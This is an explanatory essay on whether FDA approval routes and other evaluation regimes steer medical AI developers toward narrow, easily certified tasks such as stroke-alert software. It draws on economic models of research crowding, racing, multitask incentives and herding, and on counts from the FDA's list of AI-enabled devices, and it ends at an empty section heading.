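# Do evaluation and approval regimes steer AI development toward easily certified narrow tasks?

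## What the question asks and how approval works

Developers of AI often have to prove that a product works before they can sell it or win anyone's trust. In an approval regime, a developer may sell or release a product only after an authority accepts evidence about it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs such a regime for medical devices, which include much medical AI software. An evaluation regime is the wider set of tests, legally required or not, that developers, buyers and officials use to judge AI systems. Success is far easier to prove at some tasks than at others. People dispute whether this difference draws developers into a few crowded tasks where success is easy to prove and away from harder ones that would be worth more.

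A small firm choosing its next product could build software that reads a CT scan of the brain and alerts a specialist to a suspected stroke. The FDA first permitted such a tool in February 2018. Its maker, Viz.ai, had submitted a study that compared the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 CT images, together with real-world evidence that the alert could reach a specialist sooner. The requirements for every later tool of this type are now public, in FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). The firm could instead build software for a task that nobody has certified, such as picking the treatment most likely to leave a stroke patient walking a year later. It would then have no precedent for how many patients to follow or what result would satisfy the agency, and it may learn the answers only after it has spent the money.

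### Steering and its neighbors

Rules and tests steer developers when developers choose different tasks than they would under other rules or tests. Finished products alone cannot establish this. Suppose the firm expects to earn $10 million from the stroke alert and $12 million from the treatment software, before certification costs. Certification costs $1 million for the alert and $5 million for the treatment software, so the firm builds the alert and gains $9 million rather than $7 million. If certification cost $2 million for either product under other rules, the firm would build the treatment software and gain $10 million rather than $8 million, so the actual rules steered it. Now suppose the treatment software would earn only $8 million. The firm would build the alert under both sets of rules, so the actual rules did not steer it. An outsider who saw only the product on sale could not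 tell the two cases apart.

The answer also depends on which alternative rules one has in mind. Comparing the current regime with no approval at all could give a different result from comparing it with one that demands the same evidence but spreads the pioneer's costs. Firms also have some choice about whether to enter the regime. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) report in *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center briefing, that some manufacturers have dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of authorization, while others avoid explicit medical claims so that their products fall outside the FDA's reach. But Stern (2022), in *The Regulation of Medical AI*, mentions anecdotes of digital health companies seeking FDA review to gain legitimacy with clinicians and insurers.

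People often confuse steering with four other things. One is concentration, which means only that many products are in one field. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analyzed 1,614 AI authorizations up to June 2026, and radiology was the lead review panel for 1,230 of them. Nobody disputes that this is concentrated. Another is crowding, which means that more developers are working on one task than would be best for society, given the other tasks they could work on. Counting products isn't enough to establish crowding. A dozen rival stroke alerts might be worth the money, since competition can lower prices and improve accuracy, or four might be enough.

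A firm herds when it chooses a project because others have chosen it, whether to learn from them or to avoid standing out. This can happen in an industry with no regulator. Gaming means passing a test without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Stroke-alert software would do this if most of the test scans that showed strokes came from one hospital and the software had learned to recognize that hospital's scanner. A developer can game a test even if no other firm works in its field. Steering can be welcome, since rules that drew firms out of crowded areas and into neglected, useful work would also be steering them.

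### Easy to certify and easy to do

Ease of certification is how cheaply, quickly and predictably a developer can show success at a task to the judge. It depends on both the task and the rules, so an agency can change it without anyone's software improving. On the day it published the stroke-alert order, the FDA also published an order on software that directs a clinician's attention to possible abnormalities on mammograms and certain other images. The order made this software easier to certify by moving it from the agency's most demanding route to its least demanding one, although finding a tumor was as hard as before.

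How hard a task is to do is separate from how hard it is to certify. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a program checks every step, and people only have to judge whether the formal statement means what the theorem says. Summaries of hospital records are closer to the opposite. A language model writes one in seconds, but to show that its summaries leave out nothing a doctor would need, experts have to reread many records and agree on what mattered in each.

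A narrow task is not necessarily easy to certify. Software that predicts ten-year survival after one particular operation has a very narrow task, but its maker may need ten years of follow-up to show that it works well. A multiple-choice exam across fifty subjects is broad, yet anyone with the answer key can mark it for almost nothing.

A task's value is separate from how narrow it is or how easily it can be certified. The stroke alert is narrow and its evidence requirements are known, and it could matter a great deal to patients, because about 795,000 people in the United States have a stroke each year and faster treatment may limit the damage. But the value relevant to a developer's choice is what one more product adds. The twentieth stroke alert, sold to a hospital that already has a good one, goes through the same certification as the second and adds very little. Critics of approval regimes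 worry most about work that is valuable but hard to certify, like the treatment software in the example. To make their case, they have to show both that certified tasks are narrow and that the tasks developers passed over would have been worth more.

### The three FDA routes

US law sorts medical devices into three classes according to the controls they need. For class I devices, such as tongue depressors, general rules are enough. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. Class III is for devices that sustain life or pose serious risk and for which those controls would not give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness. As the FDA explains in the stroke-alert order, the law automatically places any device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976 in class III, whatever its risk. To get a new product into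 a lower class, its maker must show that it resembles an earlier device or persuade the agency to create a new classification for it.

**510(k) clearance** is based on a new device's equivalence to an earlier one, called the predicate. FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* recommends searching the agency's database for a predicate by product code, a three-letter label for each generic category of device. The predicate must be a legally marketed device that does not require premarket approval, though its maker may have stopped selling it. The applicant must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate. According to Stern, this means that the two must have the same intended use. If the new device's technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is as safe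 and effective as the predicate. Applicants can often show equivalence without a clinical trial. Sandalow and colleagues point out that clearance also does not certify clinical benefit.

A company entering the stroke-alert market must also meet the special controls for that type of device. It must describe its algorithm in detail, specify its test protocol in advance, and show that the software triages scans effectively, for example by shortening the time before a clinician reviews an urgent one. The test data must include enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types to estimate performance separately for each.

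A developer following an already cleared device knows what the FDA will ask for, but its first submission may still fall short. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the developer Harrison.ai to exempt certain radiology software from further 510(k) review when the manufacturer already held a clearance. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that it had at some point put on hold every application it cleared under one such product code over several years, in each case partly because of deficiencies in performance testing. Many of the applicants already had an authorization for similar software.

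**A De Novo grant** is the route for a novel device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate, so the applicant has to make the whole case for it. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* lists what the applicant should provide: a recommended class, proposed special controls if that class is II, an explanation of why those controls would reasonably assure safety and effectiveness, and a comparison of the probable benefits and risks. If the agency declines the request, the device stays in class III and the applicant may not sell it. If the agency grants it, the device gets a new classification and can serve as a predicate for later ones. The agency also publishes a summary of the evidence, which it describes as a resource for manufacturers that want to use the device as a predicate, so competitors can learn what evidence was enough from work the first applicant paid for.

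Viz.ai took this route, filing its request on September 29, 2017 and receiving the grant 137 days later. Review of the first device of its kind therefore need not be slow once the evidence is ready. The grant established the product code QAS, which 85 later clearances have used.

**Premarket approval** is the route for class III devices. The applicant must supply direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, typically from clinical studies. A later competitor cannot use the approved device as a predicate unless the FDA moves that type of device to a lower class. Stern cites earlier work, also by Stern, which found that the first firm in a new product code on this route spent longer in the approval process than later firms.

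The fees follow the same order. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* sets the amounts below for fiscal 2027, and qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of them. Applicants also have to pay for studies and wait for a decision.

| Route | What the applicant must show | Standard fee | What a later rival can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a predicate, and compliance with any special controls | $28,653 | The cleared device, as a predicate |
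| De Novo grant | That general or special controls reasonably assure safety and effectiveness, and that probable benefits outweigh probable risks | $191,020 | The new class, its controls and the device as a predicate |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness directly, typically with clinical studies | $636,732 | No predicate, unless the FDA later lowers the class |

Researchers use product codes as a rough measure of what a device does, and they are rougher for AI than for most hardware. Stern describes devices that share a code as "very good to excellent substitutes for one another". That is plausible for coronary stents, but less so for software under the code QAS. FDA's *Product Classification* defines QAS as covering software that flags any time-sensitive medical image for review, and the definition mentions neither stroke nor the brain. A stroke alert and an alert for a blood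 clot in the lung would both fit, although a hospital could not use one in place of the other.

### Why each authorization covers a stated task

On every route, the manufacturer must state the device's intended use (its general purpose) and its indications for use (the conditions, patients and settings it is for). Reviewers judge the device against that statement. The stroke-alert regulation describes software that notifies clinicians about an image but does not mark a spot on the image or remove any case from the reading queue. If the same software could also make a diagnosis, clearance under this regulation would not allow its maker to sell it for that purpose.

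A firm that extends its software to a new condition therefore usually goes back to the agency. The company Aidoc has 35 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices but only six product names, and Alshahrani found that most of the entries were successive clearances of its triage software for different findings. The FDA does let firms agree on some future updates in advance, provided the device stays within its intended use. When it refused the Harrison.ai petition, it defended separate reviews on the grounds that the data, the clinical expertise and the method for deciding the right answer may not carry over from one condition to another. That is a reasonable point about safety, but it also means that a developer with one versatile model has to produce separate evidence for each condition.

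Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended use. RSNA, a society of radiologists, noted in a comment on the petition that foundation models can already do a broad range of tasks with minimal training for each. Sandalow and colleagues list the meaning of "intended use" for generative systems among the FDA's open questions. They also report that some members of an FDA advisory committee compared regulating language models to evaluating doctors, with standardized materials and supervised use. Outside medicine, models face a wider range of evaluators. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and buyers try the models on their own work. Many models are also trained with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks of their answers, such as whether code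 passes a test. Governments have recently begun testing models too. Most of these evaluations do not determine whether a model may be sold for one stated task, so any steering has to work largely through reputation, sales or training.

### The views in dispute

One view holds that approval rules steer development because the evidence needed for approval costs less to produce once another company has gone first. Stern reports that regulatory uncertainty in medical devices has been associated with disadvantages for first movers and with fewer novel products from small firms, which gives this view some support.

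A rival view is that other causes explain the pattern, including the supply of standardized digital images, how well deep learning suits image reading, how hospitals and insurers pay, and the products firms already sell. If that is right, developers would have built much the same things under any plausible rules.

Others think that clear standards direct effort toward useful work, because they show developers what counts as success and keep weak products from competing with good ones. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organizations, took a similar position when it opposed the petition. *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, in Radiology Business, quotes the coalition's statement that the current framework "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms".

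## Why firms crowd into the same projects: the economic models

In the earlier example, the firm choosing between a stroke alert and treatment software had no competitors. Usually, what a firm can earn from a product depends on who else is building it. Economists have several models of how this can lead firms to choose the same projects, and most include no regulator. If firms would crowd into the same projects without a regulator, a crowded list of approved products is weak evidence that the approval rules caused the crowding.

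### Two firms and two projects

Suppose two firms each pick one of two projects. The easy project succeeds with probability 0.8 and is worth 10, and the hard one succeeds with probability 0.3 and is worth 20. These values are what society gains, and for simplicity the firms collect all of it. If both firms pick the same project, each succeeds or fails independently, and they split the project's expected value.

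A firm working alone expects 8 from the easy project (0.8 × 10) and 6 from the hard one (0.3 × 20). If both firms work on the easy project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.96, so the project has an expected value of 9.6 and each firm expects 4.8. Once one firm has taken the easy project, the second firm prefers the hard one, where it expects 6. With the firms split this way, their combined expected value is 14, and no other arrangement produces more.

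Each firm now also pays an upfront approval cost of 0.5 for the easy project or 2 for the hard one. The newcomer expects 4.3 from the easy project and 4.0 from the hard one, so it joins the first firm on the easy project. Together the two firms expect 8.6 after costs, compared with 11.5 if they split up. Without approval costs, the newcomer would give up 1.2 by joining the easy project, so it joins once approval for the hard project costs over 1.2 more than approval for the easy one. With a fixed number of firms, only this difference in approval costs affects the newcomer's choice. If approval cost 2 for either project, the firms would still split up, even though they would pay more for approval in total.

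Crowding can also happen without approval costs. If the hard project is worth 15 rather than 20, the newcomer joins the easy one, because the easy project offers it 4.8 and the hard one 4.5.

| Case | Newcomer's gain from joining the easy project | Newcomer's gain from the hard project | Total if both choose easy | Total if they split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval costs, hard project worth 20 | 4.8 | **6.0** | 9.6 | 14.0 |
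| Approval costs 0.5 (easy) and 2 (hard) | **4.3** | 4.0 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| Approval costs 2 for either | 2.8 | **4.0** | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| No approval costs, hard project worth 15 | **4.8** | 4.5 | 9.6 | 12.5 |

(Bold marks the newcomer's choice.)

The newcomer's interest differs from society's because much of what it earns on the easy project comes from the other firm. By joining, it raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.96, which adds 1.6 in expected value, but it collects 4.8. The other 3.2 comes from the first firm, whose share falls from 8 to 4.8. Economists call this business stealing. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, give the example of a heart treatment that is only slightly better than existing drugs but captures nearly the whole market.

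In the same example, crowding caused by approval costs is not always bad for society. A newcomer adds 1.6 on the easy project and 6 on the hard one, so society does better with one firm on each until approval for the hard project costs 4.4 more than for the easy one. When the gap is between 1.2 and 4.4, the newcomer joins the easy project and society loses. When the gap is larger than 4.4, two firms on the easy project are the better outcome, unless someone finds a cheaper way to prove that the hard project works. The example counts what developers spend on evidence but not the harm that patients avoid when an agency keeps out a product that doesn't work.

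Business stealing can make firms spend too much on research in one field, but Bryan and Williams find that firms spend too little on research as a whole. They report that the benefits to society appear to be much larger than the benefits to the firms that pay for it, even after allowing for racing and business stealing. One study they cite estimates that the benefits to society are at least twice as large. The concern here is therefore which projects firms choose. A policy that made all research less profitable would reduce crowding, but it would probably do more harm than good.

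### Racing toward easy projects

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identified two reasons why firms do research in the wrong direction: they race for easy but less valuable projects, and they work on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger part of the value those inventions create. In their model, firms can move researchers between projects at no cost, and two firms working on one invention do not duplicate each other's work, so doubling the effort makes discovery twice as fast. Under these assumptions, the best plan is for all firms to work on the same project and then move together to the next, so firms go wrong by taking the projects in the wrong order.

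Firms can also crowd into difficult projects. In the two-firm example without approval costs, suppose the hard project is worth 20 and rivals can easily copy the easy product, so its maker keeps only half its value. A firm alone on the easy project now expects 4. If it joins its rival on the hard project, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 0.51, and its half of the expected value is 5.1. Both firms therefore choose the hard project, and the expected value to society is 10.2 instead of 14. So whether a theory of racing predicts crowding into easy work depends on how much of each product's value its maker can keep.

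Bryan and Lemus later built a smaller, simpler model of the race with Guillermo Marshall, in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (2022). In an epidemic, firms can work on a vaccine worth 10 or a drug worth 6. The two are partial substitutes, so whichever comes second loses half its value. Inventing the vaccine first yields a total of 10 + 3 = 13, while inventing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11. The model assumes that firms collect the full social value of what they invent, and that the drug is enough quicker to develop that it offers a higher expected payoff per year of work.

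Suppose a lone firm would need ten years on average to develop the vaccine and five to develop the drug, and that firms discount future payoffs at 5 percent a year. If one or two firms are all working on the vaccine, none has a reason to switch. With three, any of them would gain by switching to the drug, although the vaccine is still the better first project for society. With more rivals, each firm has a smaller chance of winning whatever comes second, so it cares more about winning something first. In general, the pull toward the quick project equals the number of rivals times the difference in expected payoff per year. Here the drug's expected payoff is 1.2 a year (6 ÷ 5) and the vaccine's is 1.0 (10 ÷ 10), so each additional firm adds 0.2 to the pull.

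This result complicates the case for cheaper approval. Bryan and colleagues list lighter regulatory burdens among the changes that bring more firms into a field. In the two-firm example, cutting approval costs equally for both projects changed nothing, because the number of firms was fixed. When firms can enter freely, the same cut can increase research but also shift it toward quick, less valuable projects.

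Bryan and colleagues also used the projects that drug companies chose in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic to estimate the size of the distortion. In their model, 74 percent more firms would have worked on vaccines under the allocation that was best for society. Most of this gap arose because firms could not collect the full social value of a vaccine. When the researchers assumed that firms could collect it, only a small part of the gap remained, which they put at 10.2 percent. Racing therefore had an effect, but a much smaller one. These figures depend on the structure of the model, since nobody observed what firms would have done if a planner had assigned the projects.

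According to Bryan and Lemus, patents and prizes may fail to correct the direction of research because they reward inventions that exist, while the right reward also depends on inventions that firms could have made but did not. In the version of the two-firm example where the hard project is worth 15, both firms already receive the full value of what they invent, yet they still crowd into the easy project. Doubling all rewards doesn't change the newcomer's choice, because the easy project would then pay an expected 9.6 and the hard one 9.0. To move the newcomer, a prize fund would have to pay more than 16 for an invention worth 15. Even that is right only if the hard project's chance of success really is 0.3. If it were 0.1, a newcomer would add 1.5 on the hard project and 1.6 on the easy one, so crowding would be the better outcome. Nobody can check the probability from finished products,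 because no one has tried the project. A version of the abstract posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution before publication made the stronger claim that patents and prizes may leave society worse off than no policy.

An approval agency has the same problem, because its files describe the products firms submitted and contain almost nothing about the ones they decided against.

### Rushing into valuable projects

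In the model in *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021), too many researchers go to the problems with high returns and solve them too soon, which at first looks like the opposite conclusion.

In this model, the number of researchers is fixed, so there cannot be too much research overall. Whoever solves a problem collects its full social value, and everyone working on it is equally likely to win. The important difference from Bryan and Lemus is that researchers get in one another's way, so each additional one raises the chance of success by less than the one before. Let *z* be the value of a problem, *m* the number of researchers working on it and *P*(*m*) the chance that they solve it. A researcher who joins expects an equal share, *P*(*m*)*z*/*m*. Researchers keep moving until this average is the same for every problem that anyone works on. Society would do best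 if the *marginal* return, *P*′(*m*)*z*, were the same everywhere, since that is what one more researcher adds.

The average return per researcher on a problem exceeds the marginal return from adding one more, and in the standard model of a patent race this gap widens as the problem gets more crowded. The number of researchers in the model rises linearly with the problem's value above some threshold, while the best number rises only with the square root. Valuable problems therefore get too many researchers and modest ones too few. In a rough calculation by Hopenhayn and Squintani, which assumed that a few problems are worth far more than the rest, the best allocation produced up to about 20 percent more value than the market did.

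That calculation leaves out time, which they expect to matter much more. One of their examples has two researchers, two periods and two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period, one researcher working alone solves a given problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. Over one period, putting both researchers on the valuable problem and splitting them up produce the same expected total, 1.5. Over two periods, splitting up at the start produces about 2.55, against 2.50 when both begin on the valuable problem. There is less need to hurry because the researchers can try the valuable problem again in the second period if it is still unsolved. But a researcher whose colleague is already on the valuable problem expects 1.25 from joining and only about 0.90 from working on the other one. Both therefore begin on the valuable problem, because each would get only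 part of the benefit of leaving it for later.

The gain from splitting up in this example is tiny. It becomes large when there are many researchers, new problems keep arriving and moving between problems takes resources. Each success then forces everyone else working on that problem to spend those resources moving to another one.

Patents don't help in this model either, but for a different reason than in Bryan and Lemus. A patent covers only the solution, so nobody owns the unsolved problem and anyone can join the race to solve it, just as anyone can drive onto a congested road. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest grants and subsidies for research that is less profitable or less likely to succeed.

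### Where the two models disagree

The two models disagree less about AI software than they seem to. Bryan and Lemus would expect too many firms on easy, low-value tasks, while Hopenhayn and Squintani would expect too many on the valuable ones. But Hopenhayn and Squintani define a "hot" area by its expected return, which is the speed of discovery times the value of the solution, minus the cost of the research. An area can therefore be hot because its problems are easy or cheap. If two problems have the same value and one is easier, their model predicts too many researchers on the easier one. They describe the model as consistent with a bias toward "low-hanging fruit".

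The models still differ on problems that are equally easy but not equally valuable. Hopenhayn and Squintani predict that too many researchers will work on the more valuable problem. In Bryan and Lemus's model, everyone should work on that problem first, so crowding there may not be a mistake. The difference comes from their assumptions about duplication. Crowding is harmless if ten teams make ten times the progress of one, but if they mostly repeat one another's work, nine of them would add more elsewhere. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth for medical AI, since companies that build the same alert each collect their own scans, train their own model and run their own validation study.

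Cheap certification should attract firms in both models if the cost of approval counts as part of a project's cost. But in the first model a crowded task is likely to have low value, while in the second it may well be the most valuable task available, and the only waste is the extra firms. The stroke alert could be an example of the second case.

Firms may also crowd into established products because the alternatives will pay off only later. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2010) compares improving petrol cars, which a firm can sell at once, with improving electric cars before there is a market for them. By the time buyers want electric cars, someone else will probably have improved on the early work, and the early inventor will earn little from it. In the model, as later improvement becomes certain, a scientist who cares only about profit spends all their time on the current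 technology, although society would still benefit if they spent some on the alternative. Acemoglu suggests that researchers with unusual interests or beliefs partly offset this by working on the neglected technology anyway. A company considering treatment software that hospitals are not yet ready to use would face a similar calculation, even if approval were free.

### When only some of the work is measured

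A firm with no rivals may also neglect valuable work if someone rewards it for only part of what it does. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. A bonus for the measured task increases effort on it. If doing more of one task makes it harder to do more of the other, the bonus also reduces effort on the unmeasured task. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

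A small calculation shows how this works. Let *m* be effort on the measured task and *u* effort on the unmeasured one, and suppose that the worker's cost of effort is

½*m*² + ½*u*² + ½*mu* − 3(*m* + *u*).

The term ½*mu* means that effort on one task makes the other harder. The last term is the satisfaction the worker gets from the job, which is why the worker does some of each task without a bonus. The worker chooses the efforts that maximize the bonus minus this cost. With no bonus, the worker puts 2 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 1.5 for each unit of measured effort raises *m* to 4 and cuts *u* to 1, and a bonus of 3 raises *m* to 6 and cuts *u* to 0. If the employer gains 1 from each unit of measured effort and 3 from each unit of unmeasured effort, total output falls from 8 to 7 to 6 as the bonus rises, while the measured result keeps improving, so the employer would do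 best with no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom offered this as one reason why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of some of the work.

In an evaluation regime, the reward for doing well on a test can take the place of the bonus. A developer of stroke software might earn a clearance or a sale because the software is accurate on a set of test scans, but earn nothing for making sure it still works after a hospital replaces its scanner. In the model, a larger reward for test accuracy reduces work on the scanner problem if the same engineers have to divide their time between the two.

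Measured and unmeasured work sometimes don't compete. Engineers who clean up the training data to get a better test score may also make the software more reliable on new scanners, so rewarding the score helps with both. Whether the two compete is an empirical question for each test, and critics of a test need evidence on it. The effect also depends on how the reward changes with the score. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the worker earns more for each additional unit of measured effort. An approval rule is often closer to a pass mark, and a firm that has comfortably passed gains nothing more from the agency by improving its score. Public rankings are more like the worker's pay, because firms can keep gaining by moving up.

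### Copying other firms

Firms may also choose the same project because they take one another's choices as evidence. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighboring restaurants. General opinion slightly favors restaurant A, but 99 of the 100 have private information that B is better. The one person whose information favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers from this choice what the first knew, which cancels out the second person's own information in favor of B. Only general opinion is left, so the second person also goes to A. Everyone after that reasons the same way, and all 100 eat at A.

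Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analyzed the same kind of process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Suppose that firms choose in turn between two equally plausible projects, and that each has a private study that identifies the better one 70 percent of the time. A firm whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own study. There is a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two studies are both wrong and that both firms choose the worse project. If so, a third firm whose study favors the better project has evidence from two studies against its own, and follows the others. It would have done so whatever its study found, so a fourth firm learns nothing new from its choice and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of every later firm, so a hundred firms may end up working on the worse project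 because of two wrong studies.

In these herding models, a firm loses nothing when others choose the same project, and it joins them because their choice suggests that the project is good. In a race, a firm joins even though the others' presence reduces what it can expect to earn. A herd is fragile because every firm after the first few has ignored its own private evidence, so it could reverse if an agency published one good study of the better project. The same study would do little to stop a race among firms that already know what each project is worth.

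A firm learns more from a rival's FDA clearance than a diner learns from someone else's choice of restaurant, because the clearance shows what evidence the agency accepts. But it doesn't show that the product has made money or helped patients, so a firm that treats it as proof of demand could make the mistake the models describe.

Managers can also have a personal reason to copy each other. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that a manager who fails along with everyone else keeps a better reputation than one who fails alone. Better evidence about the projects would not remove this motive.

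### The streetlight effect

Even if firms hide nothing from one another, knowing that one project is fairly good can stop them from looking for a better one. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, using a model, a laboratory experiment and data on genetic research. The title refers to the parable of people who search where the light is.

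In the model, each person chooses a project in each of two periods. A project has a low, medium or high value, and nobody knows which until someone tries it. After the first period, everyone sees the value of every project that anyone tried. In the basic version, people who choose the same project all receive its full value, so there is no business stealing.

The researchers give an example with five people and five projects. Each project has a 70 percent chance of being worth 0, a 10 percent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 15. If nobody has any information, each person tries a different project, and in the second period they all move to the best one. They find a project worth 15 about 67 percent of the time, and each person expects to earn about 14.6 over the two periods. If everyone instead learns at the start that one particular project is worth 6, exploring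 becomes less attractive. An untried project is worth only 3.6 on average, so a person who explores gives up 2.4 in the first period. In return, that person has a 20 percent chance of finding a project worth 15 and earning 9 more in the second period, an expected gain of 1.8. Because this is less than 2.4, everyone chooses the known project in both periods and earns 12, which is less than they would expect to earn without the accurate information.

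This happens because a discovery helps the whole group. A person who explores gives up 2.4 and expects to gain only 1.8, but each of the other four people also expects to gain 1.8, for a group total of 9, so everyone would like somebody else to explore. The effect requires a known project good enough to tempt individuals and an unknown one good enough to be worth the group's search. If the best projects are very rare, the group loses little by not looking, and if they are common, people look for them anyway.

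The laboratory experiment followed the same design. The researchers recruited 180 participants in December 2024 and had groups of five look for gems hidden in five mountains. In some rounds the participants started with no information, and in others they saw what one mountain contained. When they saw a medium-value gem, they explored 39 percentage points less of the unknown territory. In rounds that had a top gem, they were 56 percentage points less likely to find it than groups with no information. Group earnings fell by only about 5 percent, since the medium gem was a decent prize. Seeing a low-value gem had no clear effect.

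Competition weakened the effect. When only three people could profit from the same mountain, seeing a medium gem reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points, roughly half as much as before. When only the first person to choose a mountain could profit, seeing one had no effect. This is the main reason for caution in applying the study to companies, because a company that copies a cleared product has to share the customers, while a scientist who follows up someone else's discovery still gets much of the credit. The streetlight effect should therefore be strongest in markets with room for many sellers.

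### Evidence from genetic research

The third part of the study looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. Scientists have more than 19,000 protein-coding genes to choose from, and approved drugs target fewer than a tenth of them. For example, a 1982 study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, a cholesterol disorder. Much of the later research focused on that gene, and scientists didn't identify the gene that causes the disease until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

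To test this more generally, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. They classed genes below the 60th percentile as low value, those from the 60th to the 90th as medium value, and those above the 90th as breakthroughs. They then compared diseases according to the best gene scientists had studied by 2000, controlling for the type of disease and the number of papers about it.

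They report in their abstract that diseases with promising early targets were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases whose early targets had failed. Their full-sample estimate is smaller, at 10.5 points, with an average delay of 1.7 years. The estimate is close to 16 only for the quarter of diseases with the fewest principal investigators, where it is 16.5 points. For the quarter with the most, it is 4.4 points and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The 10.5-point estimate better summarizes the overall pattern, and the difference between the two groups fits the prediction that competition weakens the effect.

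A simple comparison like this could mislead because some diseases may have no breakthrough gene to find, so a medium-value result may be the best anyone could get. The researchers addressed this partly by looking at timing. After scientists found a medium-value gene, the number of new genes they explored each year fell by 24 percent of the average, with no decline beforehand. Among diseases with a breakthrough by 2019, an early medium-value gene was still associated with a longer delay before the breakthrough.

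They also used an instrumental variable, a source of variation that should affect the outcome only through the cause under study. Scientists can study a human gene more cheaply if laboratory mice have a matching one, and human genes with a match entered the literature 2.6 years earlier on average than those without. For each disease, the researchers calculated what share of the mouse-matched candidate genes were of medium value. The share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Where this share was high, scientists were more likely to have a medium-value gene as their best early result, because those genes were convenient to study, not because of any judgment about the disease.

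This method gave an effect of 60 percentage points, which is too large to take at face value. The comparison group includes diseases for which scientists already had a breakthrough by 2000, and those count as successes automatically. They make up more than half of all the diseases in the data. The instrument may also be flawed, because a disease with many medium-value genes among its cheap candidates may have fewer breakthrough genes among them. That would delay a breakthrough even if scientists searched as widely as ever. In addition, the scores partly reflect how many sources support a link, and they come from a database covering research up to 2019, so a gene's rank may depend on how much attention it later received. The direction of the effect agrees with the experiment, but its size in real research remains uncertain.

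A simpler finding in the mouse data bears more directly on certification. Scientists turned first to the genes that were cheap to study, although a match in mice doesn't show whether a gene matters for a particular disease. The cost of evidence therefore affected what they worked on, with no approval agency involved. A company that can use an existing device as its predicate has a similar cost advantage.

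## What the FDA's records of AI devices show

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, and most claims about where medical AI developers concentrate come from counting the entries on that list. Alshahrani's count, the most complete, shows annual authorizations rising from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. About 60 percent of the entries date from 2023 or later, so studies that used older versions of the list cover only a minority of its current entries.

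### Specialties, routes and product codes

Radiology accounts for 76.2 percent of the entries, followed by cardiovascular devices with 9.5 percent and neurology with 4.5 percent. 510(k) clearance was the route to market for 96.2 percent of the devices, while 40 received De Novo grants and 21 received premarket approval. The entries fall under 181 product codes. Five of these cover 49.1 percent of the entries, while 87 appear only once.

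The top five product codes cover half of all AI devices, but they are too broad to show that developers concentrate on a few certified tasks. The largest, with 305 entries, covers automated processing of radiological images, and the next, with 161, covers radiological image-processing systems. The other three are for ultrasound machines, CT scanners and MRI scanners. None of the five names a disease. A CT scanner that uses AI to remove noise from its pictures has the same code as one that uses AI to position the patient. Companies whose devices share a code may therefore be working on quite different problems.

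Scanners also make radiology's share of the list harder to interpret. Codes for imaging equipment account for 399 entries, about a quarter of the list, and seven large manufacturers hold 72 percent of them. A company that adds AI to a scanner it already sells has hardly chosen radiology over another field. But even if all 399 entries went through the radiology panel, leaving them out would only reduce radiology's share from 76 to 68 percent.

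Only 1.5 percent of radiology entries came through De Novo or premarket approval, the routes for novel or high-risk products, compared with 11.2 percent of entries in other specialties. The gap remained when Alshahrani adjusted for the period. Alshahrani attributes it to the stock of predicates that radiology built up early, beginning with a mammography system authorized in 1998, while new devices in other specialties more often have none. Radiology products are therefore probably easier to certify, but this doesn't establish that the easier route attracted their developers. If companies chose radiology because it had plenty of digital images, they could have used the same predicates, and the record would look the same. The list also omits each device's risk class, which largely determines whether it needs premarket approval.

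Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, found that among the 952 entries on the list in November 2024, the median review took 134 days for a 510(k) application and 264 days for a De Novo request. Individual 510(k) reviews took from 7 to 722 days, so having a predicate did not guarantee a quick decision. These figures exclude the time companies spent gathering evidence before they applied.

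### The product code for stroke alerts

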